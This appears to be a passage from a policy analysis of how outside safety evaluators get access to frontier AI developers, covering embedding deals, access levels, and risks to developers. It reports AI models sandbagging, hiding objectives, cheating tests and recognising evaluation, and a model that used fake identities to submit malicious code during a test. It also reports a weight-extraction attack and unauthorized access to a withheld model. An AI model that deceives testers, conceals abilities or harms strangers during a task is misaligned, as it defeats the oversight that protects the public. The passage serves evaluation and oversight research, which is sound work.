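Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in negotiations both companies at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams.

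OpenAI followed on 16 November with arrangements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, is to check whether OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire works on interpretability, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

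| Arrangement | People and time | Limits on access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October 2026 | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models and data; employees approved by OpenAI | Redactions of confidential information; employees' statements need confirmation |
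| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, from December 2026 | A handful of models and selected internal tests | Redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

Anthropic gives its most generous terms only to METR, which has the highest of the three tiers of access that Reuters describes. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

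### What OpenAI's evaluators may do

Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. In return, Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

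The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. Transluce will be able to study at least one such model, but the public will learn only about models that OpenAI has released, which outsiders could already examine to some extent. If Apollo is right that grave risks can arise during internal use, a central institute working under these terms could discover the most important facts and be unable to share them with most of its member governments.

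Evaluators' access to employees is also limited. Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only to people OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. None had access to the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that evaluators can ask to speak to others.

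Under a further condition quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. This protects the company from rumours, but when an employee gives a warning, the public may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

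Employees may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October 2026 for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Permission to interview staff is much less useful if they think they could lose their jobs for answering candidly.

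Mowshowitz's verdict on the programme is fair. He is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but he does not think it has kept Altman's promise. Mother Jones is harsher, and its tone warrants some caution because its publisher has sued OpenAI. But its main complaint, that the company has the final say over much of the investigation, matches the terms the evaluators have published.

### How much readers can check

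METR's earlier work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what happens when a well-placed outsider tries to publish. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks there, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They held about 15 interviews and concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

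Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others develop AI faster, which would increase the risks. He also said this review was separate from the embedded evaluators Amodei had promised, so later reports may contain more detail.

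McCandlish's argument is reasonable, but readers have to trust METR, because nobody outside the two organisations can check its estimate for mistakes as other physicists can check a CERN result. A central institute that published on these terms would be closer to an auditor than to a laboratory, and readers would have to rely partly on its reputation where they would normally rely on evidence.

METR used its freedom to disagree in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer that could veto findings might well have blocked the statement about the threshold.

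An evaluator that hopes to be invited back may also censor itself. METR is unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It writes that it depends on good relations with companies, and that this affected both the project's design and smaller judgments. It challenged relatively few redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. Each decision may have been sensible, but together they favour the companies, and no contract would reveal them. An institute backed by many member governments could probably be blunter with companies.

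A central institute would also have its own money. METR accepts no payment from developers for its assessments, although they give it free use of their models, and Transluce is charging OpenAI no fee. By contrast, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to work as an embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Public funding would remove this conflict of interest, which is one of the better arguments for having a central institute do the embedding.

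### Users among rivals

CERN's users are rivals too, but they compete to publish first. Two large teams, ATLAS and CMS, look for many of the same particles with separate detectors, and each has to publish what it finds to get credit for a discovery. AI developers compete by keeping secrets, so a visiting researcher who would be an asset at CERN could leak valuable information from an AI company.

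Anthropic withholds its models' architecture, or internal design, from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company says it will generally try to share the design, after an internal review, if an investigation requires it. The embedded METR team also works separately from the rest of METR, and even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

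METR already had similar precautions of its own. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to unreleased models by codenames.

If a central institute placed teams inside five developers and followed these rules, its team at OpenAI could not tell its team at Anthropic about a fault it had found, even if both companies' models had it. The institute would contain five small research communities instead of the single one that Ho and colleagues hoped for, and its director might not be allowed to know everything that any one team knew.

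The teams could still share some of their work. A better way to detect deception is useful at every developer and need not reveal how any one model works. They could also share which tests models manage to cheat on and how many people and weeks an investigation needs. CERN's approach therefore transfers fairly well to research on methods but badly to findings about particular unreleased models, and those findings are the main reason for working inside the companies.

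Embedding outside researchers at developers harms the developers' own safety teams much less than hiring from those teams does. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI total twelve people, and neither developer has to give up a researcher to host them. The institute would still need experienced people to send, and developers might later try to hire them or buy the whole organisation. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

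The hardest staffing question is how to rotate evaluators between developers. Evaluators who stay at one developer for years will come to know it well, but may start to see its problems as its employees do. If they move to a competitor, they keep their independence and can compare the two companies. The institute's members want that comparison more than anything else from them, but it is also what the developers would most like to prevent. A gap between postings might satisfy both sides if evaluators spent it on open research at the institute and it lasted until their knowledge of the developer was out of date. At the current pace of AI development, that might take only a year or so.

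## Which kinds of access safety research needs

Access to a developer's models can mean anything from an API key to working alongside the engineers training its next model. A central institute would have to specify what it wants, because each research project needs particular kinds of access, and developers grant some more readily than others. Researchers have recently sorted access into levels and run experiments on what the deeper levels add.

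### Model, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what outsiders may do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. The paper is about tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack, but the division suits other safety research too. It also aims to clarify the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which commits the developers that sign it to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not say what that means.

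Black-box access means using a model through an API, without seeing inside it. White-box access lets a researcher inspect or change the weights and the computations between input and output. Grey-box access offers a partial view of those computations or a limited way of altering the model.

Black-box access can include much more than an ordinary customer gets, without revealing the model's weights. A developer might offer access to a "helpful-only" version, which has not had the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, or to checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. It could also let testers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and switch off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous inputs and outputs.

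The information Charnock and colleagues describe covers the training data, how the developer deploys the model, the developer's own test results and the model's safeguards. Suppose a model fails to answer a question about a dangerous virus. The training data may have lacked the material, the model may have learned to refuse, or its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before every conversation) may forbid the subject. A tester who knows none of this could mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. Developers can disclose more or less about each of these matters. For test results, disclosure ranges from a bare assurance, like the one OpenAI gave METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own, to a full set of internal reports and transcripts.

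The EU code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate length for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. A week is long enough to run existing tests, but usually too short to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. A longer period delays the product, and the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, so that the version it releases differs from the one the evaluators saw.

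Extensive access of one kind rarely makes up for a lack of another. For example, some models contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes their behaviour. Charnock and colleagues think a backdoor would be very hard to find from outputs alone, even with the entire training dataset. Deeper access also takes longer to use, so full white-box access for three days would be less useful than it seems.

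### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these parts into three levels. Access Level 1 (AL1) consists of black-box access, basic information and at least 20 business days for testing. It includes the helpful-only version, the checkpoints, the chain of thought and the option to switch off the classifiers. A researcher at this level can measure how a model behaves without its safeguards, try to break those safeguards and compare the model with earlier versions. They can document faults but seldom establish the cause, and they can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs that users will eventually send. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for minor updates and low-risk models. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fewer than 20 business days, so their access did not meet AL1.

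AL2 adds fine-tuning, which is further training on examples that the researcher chooses. Fine-tuning shows what a model can be made to do with a little effort, which gives a better idea of the upper limit of its abilities. Researchers with AL2 access also learn how the classifiers respond, how the developer ran its own tests, and what probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced.

Access to a model's output probabilities can save testers a great deal of work. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer with probability p, a tester who can only collect answers needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or about 30,000 attempts if p is one in 10,000. But a language model writes its answer in small pieces and computes a probability for each one. If the API returns these probabilities for text the tester supplies, the tester can multiply them to get the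 probability of the whole answer from a single query. The result covers only one exact wording, so testers still have to sample when an answer could take thousands of forms.

At AL3 the researcher can see and alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. They also get the classifiers themselves and the gradients, which show how the result would change if any of the model's numbers changed slightly. The developer provides its internal test reports and a detailed account of its training data, and gives them more than 20 business days. Interpretability researchers could then look for an internal sign of dishonesty, suppress it and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They could do little of this at AL2, which doesn't include activations.

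Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private. Developers could provide AL3 without handing over a copy of the weights by letting researchers send commands through a controlled channel to the developer's own computers, which is called structured access. Charnock and colleagues believe developers can already provide AL2.

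The boundaries between the levels are unsettled. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, adopt the same three levels after consulting 39 experts, but they put the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put them in AL1. An institute whose contract promised "AL1 access" might therefore have no right to read the model's reasoning, so it would be wiser to list each item in the contract. Hurel and colleagues also separate permission to read a model's internals from permission to change them. That distinction would be worth including in a contract, because an interpretability researcher can find a suspicious pattern by reading the internals but usually has to alter it to show that it causes anything.

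### What deeper access has added in experiments

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known argument for deep access. As Hurel and colleagues summarise, black-box testers can try only a limited number of inputs, their choice reflects their own assumptions, and they may misjudge why a model gave an answer because they know too little about its design. Casper and colleagues concluded that rigorous audits may require white-box access together with information about how the developer trained the model and what controls it added.

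Researchers have since tested this with auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model and see whether people or AI agents can find it without being told what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), four teams with differing access investigated a model that secretly pursued high scores by exploiting flaws in how its answers were judged. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, it's difficult to separate the effect of access from that of skill, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer.

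In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave the same team different levels of access. A model sandbags when it conceals its abilities during a test. One group, mostly from AISI, prepared five models. Two did worse on certain tests than they could have, and three were honest but had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. Another group of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours and could question the models, read transcripts and examine activations, but could not train anything.

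The team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly labeled all three honest models as sandbaggers, including a small public model padded with idle layers to make it look larger. In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and was allowed to fine-tune the models. Training a model on a single correct answer was enough to bring out its hidden abilities, and the team caught the sandbagger it had missed. But the same training also improved some honest models, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than expected from tossing a coin.

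Access to activations helped less than it could have. The team used deception probes, simple programs that read a model's activations and estimate whether it is being dishonest. The probes correctly pointed to one of the sandbaggers on many tests. But harmless verbal habits in other models also set them off, so the team did not trust them. Taylor and colleagues caution that one team and a handful of models cannot give a reliable detection rate. They had also trained the sandbaggers on purpose, and a model that learned to sandbag by itself might be easier or harder to catch.

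Two other experiments favour black-box methods. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) taught models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. A second, smaller model then had to guess the secret using various tools. White-box tools improved its guesses, but a black-box technique called prefilling improved them more. In prefilling, the tester writes the first words of a model's reply, such as "My secret is", and lets it continue.

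Sheshadri and colleagues made a much larger comparison. They took 14 undesirable behaviours, such as flattery and a hidden preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained each into a model in four ways, which gave 56 models. They also trained every model not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses at the behaviour.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts with ordinary conversation alone. It did best, at 58.0%, with a tool in which another model wrote many varied passages of plain text for the suspect model to continue. The white-box tools raised the agent's success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but made its results slightly worse than conversation alone on models trained more thoroughly not to confess. On the hardest models, no tool, white-box or not, added more than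 2.1 percentage points.

The gap is weaker evidence against white-box access than it appears, because some of it is due to how the agent used its tools. The best black-box tools generated dozens of good prompts, which left the agent little to do, while the white-box tools returned long, noisy output that it often failed to interpret. In one case, the internal features of a model that cheated on programming tests referred directly to the format of such tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help, and experienced people might also do better.

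The behaviours also suited black-box tools. A model that flatters its users will do so for anyone who asks the right question, so the problem is finding that question. A sandbagging model may show only a believable low score. In Taylor and colleagues' game, asking many more questions did not help, but fine-tuning did. Casper and colleagues' argument therefore holds up well for hidden abilities but, so far, less well for hidden habits such as flattery.

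White-box access can also help testers decide where to look. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's internal representation of a concept and measures the effect on the model's decisions. The method often found substantial bias where a standard black-box test had found little, and a different black-box test then confirmed that the bias was real. Testers who could see only the model's outputs could also have run that second black-box test, but they would have had little reason to after the first one found little bias.

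An institute negotiating with developers should note that some of the access these experiments count as black-box goes beyond a standard API. Cywiński and colleagues, for example, let the model continue a half-written message from the user, and the most successful tool in *AuditBench* also did without the usual chat format. Such features reveal nothing about the weights, but on present evidence they would be more useful than access to the activations for an institute looking for hidden habits.

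### Whether interpretability needs the newest models

Ho and colleagues claimed in 2023 that API access could be enough to develop evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They thought interpretability research would need the weights and architecture, but perhaps not those of the latest models, which developers guard most closely. If they were right, the access problem would be much easier to solve.

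Recent work suggests that public models are adequate for inventing interpretability methods. The teams led by Taylor and Sheshadri did their main experiments on versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a public model from 2024. Cywiński and colleagues used the same model and a smaller one from Google, Gemma 2 9B. An older model can even be preferable. Cywiński and colleagues chose models for which other researchers had already published sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's activations into features that people can interpret. All three groups also had to retrain their models to plant a fault, which few developers would let outsiders do to a new product.

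It is much less clear that a method developed on an old model will work on a new one. In *AuditBench*, tools that helped with models trained in one way were useless or harmful with models trained in another, although the underlying model was the same. Sheshadri and colleagues admit that nobody knows which of their models most resemble future frontier models, and they advise testing every tool on many kinds of model. The faults they planted may also be unusually easy to detect, because narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces in a model's activations. None of these experiments settles the question, because none tried a method on an old model and then on a current frontier model.

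Some questions are about one particular model. If a government wants to know whether a developer's newest system is deceiving its testers, studying its predecessor will not answer the question. So Ho and colleagues were probably right about developing methods, but testing those methods and applying them to frontier models requires white-box access to those models. This suggests that a central institute's interpretability researchers could start on public models immediately, and the institute could ask developers for white-box access once it had a method worth trying.

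Ho and colleagues' view of evaluations now looks too optimistic. An API is enough to develop a test and run it on a model that performs as well as it can. If models may sandbag, the tester also needs to fine-tune them, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this routinely. Evaluations, which seemed the easiest research to do from outside, therefore need AL2 when the result matters most.

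### Days instead of weeks

Testers often get less access in practice than a contract suggests. In July 2026, some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that they had far less time than before to test models awaiting release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection to the model, and they soon reached its usage cap.

Suppose, for example, that four organisations share a connection that accepts 20 queries a minute, so each can send five. Making the 30,000 attempts needed to catch a one-in-10,000 answer would then take each organisation 100 hours of continuous use, most of a five-day evaluation, and would check for only one rare behaviour. An institute could not speed this up with its own computers, because the model runs on the developer's.

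Taylor and colleagues' game gives an idea of what a team can do in that time. In the first phase, the team worked for 160 person-hours, equal to four people working for a week, and got four of five answers wrong. It had five models to examine, but it had prepared its methods beforehand. Although the team had the access it needed, even after the second phase it had run out of time to set up fine-tuning for tests in which models use software tools. Later analysis showed that this fine-tuning would have raised the second sandbagger's score on a hacking test by 35 percentage points, probably enough to expose it.

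Tests are getting harder to build. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that his firm had been asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, based on unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments are among the other bidders. Large evaluations also need increasing computing power. A well-funded institute could solve these problems by itself, but not the problems of time and shared connections.

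Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says the time and usage limits exist because testers depend on developers' goodwill. He also says that models have begun to cheat more and to recognise when they are being tested. This makes short evaluations even less informative, because a model that behaves well for a few days may be doing so only because it has noticed the test.

### Data, early versions and internal models

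Some research needs little contact with the finished model. To find out why a model flatters its users, a researcher might search the training data for examples that reward flattery. This would not require access to the model's weights. A description of the dataset is a poor substitute, since researchers often don't know what they are looking for until they have read some of the data. Charnock and colleagues class controlled searches of this kind as the fullest kind of disclosure, and found no developer that had told outsiders more about its data than AL1 requires.

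With AL1 access, a researcher can query checkpoints from a model's training to find out when a fault first appeared. Testing a remedy would require going back to a checkpoint and repeating part of the training differently, as Chen and colleagues' agents did with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That takes at least the fine-tuning access of AL2, on a model that the developer never intended to release.

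Models used only inside a company don't fit these levels of access well. Evaluation periods normally end with a release, and an internal model may have no release date. To study the risks that Apollo Research sees in internal use, researchers would need access from training until the company stops using the model. They would also need to know what the model is allowed to do, such as whether it can run its own experiments or change the company's code. With this information, which would be most of what they lacked, black-box access might be enough to begin with.

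The table shows the minimum level of access at which each kind of research is worth attempting. The levels come from Charnock and colleagues. Where a project needs items from two levels, the table shows the higher one.

| Research | Least access to the model | Other needs | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming a product's safeguards | Black-box, with the safeguards on | A list of the safeguards; a generous usage limit | AL1 |
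| Testing abilities with safeguards off | Black-box, with a helpful-only version and no classifiers | System prompt; chain of thought; at least 20 business days | AL1 |
| Searching for hidden habits | Black-box, with prefilling and free choice of text format | Thousands of queries | AL1 with extra features |
| Testing for concealed abilities | Fine-tuning | Correct answers to train on; time to repeat tests | AL2 |
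| Measuring rare behaviour | Probabilities of the model's words | An API that scores supplied text | AL2 |
| Inventing interpretability methods | Weights of an older public model | Computers of the institute's own | None from developers |
| Applying interpretability to a new model | Activations and gradients, with permission to change them | More than 20 business days | AL3 |
| Tracing behaviour to training data | Black-box | Searches of the dataset | AL3 |
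| Dating a fault in training | Black-box, with checkpoints | An outline of the stages of training | AL1 |
| Testing a remedy on an early version | Fine-tuning of checkpoints | Details of the original training | AL2 or AL3 |
| Studying models used only internally | Black-box, from training onwards | The model's permissions and uses inside the company | No exact match |

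## Why developers limit access, and which safeguards could change their minds

Developers give outsiders less access than they could because outsiders might steal from them, embarrass them or take up their engineers' time. A safeguard against one of these problems may not help with the others.

### What outsiders could take

Theft of the weights is the worst case because nobody can undo it. A thief could run the model indefinitely, train away its safeguards and pass on copies. In February 2023 Meta sent the files for its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as Hurel and colleagues recount. Researchers who work through an API never hold the weights, so an institute without its own copy could cause a theft only if someone used its connection to break into the developer's systems.

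A competitor can imitate a model without breaking into the developer's systems. In distillation, it sends the model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models through the API. A safety institute's work could look much the same to a developer, because the institute might also send thousands of varied prompts from one account. Competitors can already buy ordinary API access, so the institute adds to the risk mainly when it gets information that customers don't. This includes the full chain of thought and the output probabilities, which are valuable to both researchers and imitators.

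Output probabilities can also reveal part of a model's design. To choose the next piece of a word, a language model condenses the text so far into a set of numbers, then multiplies them by a fixed matrix to get a score for every piece in its vocabulary. The size of that set is the network's width. If the width is 8,000 and the vocabulary has 100,000 pieces, all 100,000 scores depend on only 8,000 numbers. A tester who collects 10,000 complete lists of scores can therefore learn the width by finding that about 8,000 of the lists are enough to reconstruct the rest. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes an attack that extracted part of a commercial model. Charnock and colleagues cite this attack as a risk of grey-box access.

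Knowing the width alone would not help a competitor much. Training methods are more valuable, and people who learn them can share them from memory. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers could pass on this knowledge unintentionally.

### Misuse, mishaps and bad news

Safety researchers often need a model without its safeguards, which criminals would also want. A malicious evaluator could, for example, use a helpful-only version to prepare a cyberattack.

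An incident in April 2026 came close to what developers fear. Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software, but members of a private online forum gained access to it. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'* reports that one of them had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work at an outside company. The group got past Anthropic's restrictions using this member's access and a guess at the model's online location, based partly on details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruitment company. Fortune (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access to it. Neither account mentions any theft of weights.

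A test can also do harm when everyone involved means well. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself judged the behaviour severe. The incident is a good argument for outside testing because it exposed a serious fault, but a developer could also conclude that outside tests harm strangers and bring its model bad publicity.

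Legal liability is a related worry. After an incident like this, it is unclear whether the tester who set up the evaluation or the company whose model wrote the code should pay for any damage. Even a test that harms nobody could produce evidence for a later lawsuit. If the institute warned a developer about a fault and the model then injured someone, the victim's lawyers could argue that the company had known about the fault. Privacy is another legal risk when researchers want training data or records of users' conversations. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, lists privacy among the valid concerns that limit many safety projects to black-box access.

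Outside testing also takes staff time. Engineers have to set up special access, answer questions and supervise visitors, often while they are trying to release the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that a company may have nobody with the experience or the time to do this work. Tests also use chips that could otherwise serve customers. The institute could pay for the chips, but it couldn't replace the engineers who know the system. A permanent contact person at the developer and a standard contract would save some of their time.

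### Telling security from commerce

Developers' security reasons for limiting access concern harm to the public, such as a criminal getting hold of a model that can write malware. Their commercial reasons concern harm to the company, such as imitation, lost secrets, bad publicity and delay. Theft of model weights can cause both kinds of harm. Developers have an incentive to present commercial objections as security ones, since the public is more likely to sympathise with security objections.

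Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic gave about 40 large technology firms early access to Mythos so that they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. A developer that trusts 40 firms with a model can hardly argue that the same access would be too dangerous for an institute with equally good security. If the firms can only query the model, though, their access is no reason to let an institute inspect its weights.

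The institute can also test a developer's stated reason for refusing access by removing the danger it cites. If the developer says it fears theft, the institute can offer to work entirely on the developer's computers and take nothing away. If the developer still refuses, it probably has another reason.

Restrictions on publication can also show whether a developer is protecting the public or itself. The public is safer if researchers don't describe how to get past a safeguard, at least until the developer has repaired it. But a ban on reporting which of two companies' models deceives its users more often protects only the company with the worse model. Some cases will remain unclear because a developer may have a real security problem that it cannot safely explain in public. It could then explain the problem in confidence to a security expert whom both sides trust.

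### Why an international institute is harder to trust

METR's embedded team at Anthropic has six people, all from one organisation. A central institute might have hundreds of researchers from dozens of countries, including rivals of the developer's home country. Any of these countries' governments might press its citizens for information. International organisations are also usually immune from national courts, so a developer might be unable to bring a claim against the institute over a leak unless the institute had agreed to arbitration.

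The number of sites matters as well. The following illustration uses invented figures. Suppose that researchers work at n sites, and that each site has an independent chance p of leaking a model in any given year. The chance that no site leaks is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 1% and n = 25, this comes to about 22%.

| Arrangement | Chance of a leak in one year | In ten years |
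|---|---|---|
| One site, 1% risk | 1% | 10% |
| One site, 5% risk | 5% | 40% |
| 25 sites, 1% risk each | 22% | 92% |
| 25 sites, 1% risk at 24 of them and 10% at the other | 29% | 97% |

Independence means that a leak at one site does not change the chance of a leak at another. Real sites would probably share software and suppliers. In the extreme case, where the only possible cause of a leak was a single flaw shared by all 25 sites, the yearly risk of a leak would be only 1%, but every site would leak at once. Spies would also break the assumption, because after failing at one site they would look for a weaker one.

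Replacing 25 ordinary sites with a single secure one that has a 1% risk would cut the total yearly risk from 22% to 1%, and even a 5% risk would be a large improvement. But a single site would be a more tempting target, and a break-in could expose the models of every developer that had supplied one. Putting everyone in one building also wouldn't make any of them more loyal or careful. Leaving the weights on the developer's computers is safer than any site the institute could run, because it creates no new copy to steal.

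Developers would have to judge an institute's security by inspecting its defences and hiring people to attack them, because a few years without a leak would not establish that it is reliable. To show with 95% confidence that the yearly risk of a leak at a site is below 1%, the institute would need about 300 site-years without one (three centuries for a single site), since 0.99^300 is about 5%.

### The RUSI study

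Hurel and colleagues' study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security think tank, is the most systematic look so far at what could go wrong when outsiders get access. In three online workshops between October and December 2025, 39 experts from developers, testing organisations, security firms and elsewhere drew up a list of risks and countermeasures. Reviewers commented on drafts in early 2026.

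The main result is a matrix of eight kinds of access and eight risks. Hurel and colleagues rate a risk high if the access is a main means of attack, medium if it makes the attack considerably easier, and low if it contributes only indirectly. The table gives some of their ratings.

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
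| Queries and outputs | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| Evaluation data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, because it could let an attacker plant a backdoor or remove safeguards. This danger applies mainly to models that other people will use. If the institute experiments on a separate copy that the developer deletes afterwards, customers will never use the altered copy, although the researchers could still misuse it themselves.

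The matrix gives even simple queries a high danger rating for bypassing safeguards, but every paying customer can already send queries, so this is a weak reason to refuse them to an institute. The matrix rates how dangerous each kind of access is in itself, but a developer needs to know how much danger the institute would add to what already exists, and how much would remain once safeguards were in place.

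The ratings are expert opinions, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real examples did not involve outside testers. In one, American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the data centres where the company trains its models. The example closest to research access is LLaMA, which leaked because Meta had distributed the files. The study is therefore stronger evidence for keeping weights on the developer's computers than for denying researchers access.

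Hurel and colleagues recommend technical, procedural and contractual measures against seven of the eight risks, but none specifically against manipulation of the model, such as planting a backdoor. They recommend, for example, that accounts expire automatically at the end of a project and that contracts protect researchers who act in good faith from legal claims. The developer would be responsible for all the technical measures, and both sides would share responsibility for most of the others. They also call for a common vocabulary for access, shared rules for granting and ending it, and systematic records of incidents. Those records would be especially useful because they could replace the experts' guesses with actual frequencies.

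Google paid for the study, and the members listed in RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* include people from Google and Google DeepMind. METR and other evaluators, who have the opposite interest, are also members, but no government or international body is. The study covers access for testing companies and independent researchers, but not for government regulators. An intergovernmental research institute would fall somewhere between the groups the study covers and the regulators it leaves out.

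### Would it help not to be a regulator?

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says developers hesitate to open their models to the EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under EU law, because it is a regulator. The paper mentions this only in passing and gives no example. But the reluctance is understandable, because an engineer who describes a model's faults to a regulator may be helping it build a case against the company.

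Developers would probably be more willing to cooperate with a research institute that has no enforcement powers. AISI has no regulatory power either, and Hurel and colleagues report that it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. This suggests that developers will cooperate with a public body that cannot punish them, although AISI's success may be due as much to its expertise and to good relations with the British government.

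Regulators would belong to the same governments that paid for the institute. If a European member could ask for the raw results and give them to the AI Office, developers would treat the institute as a branch of that office. The institute could promise to give regulators only what it published, except in an emergency. Governments might accept this for research on methods, but they would find it much harder to accept if the institute found that a model already on sale in their countries was dangerous. The institute would also lose leverage, because developers who are wary of the AI Office cannot simply ignore it.

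### Safeguards and the research they permit

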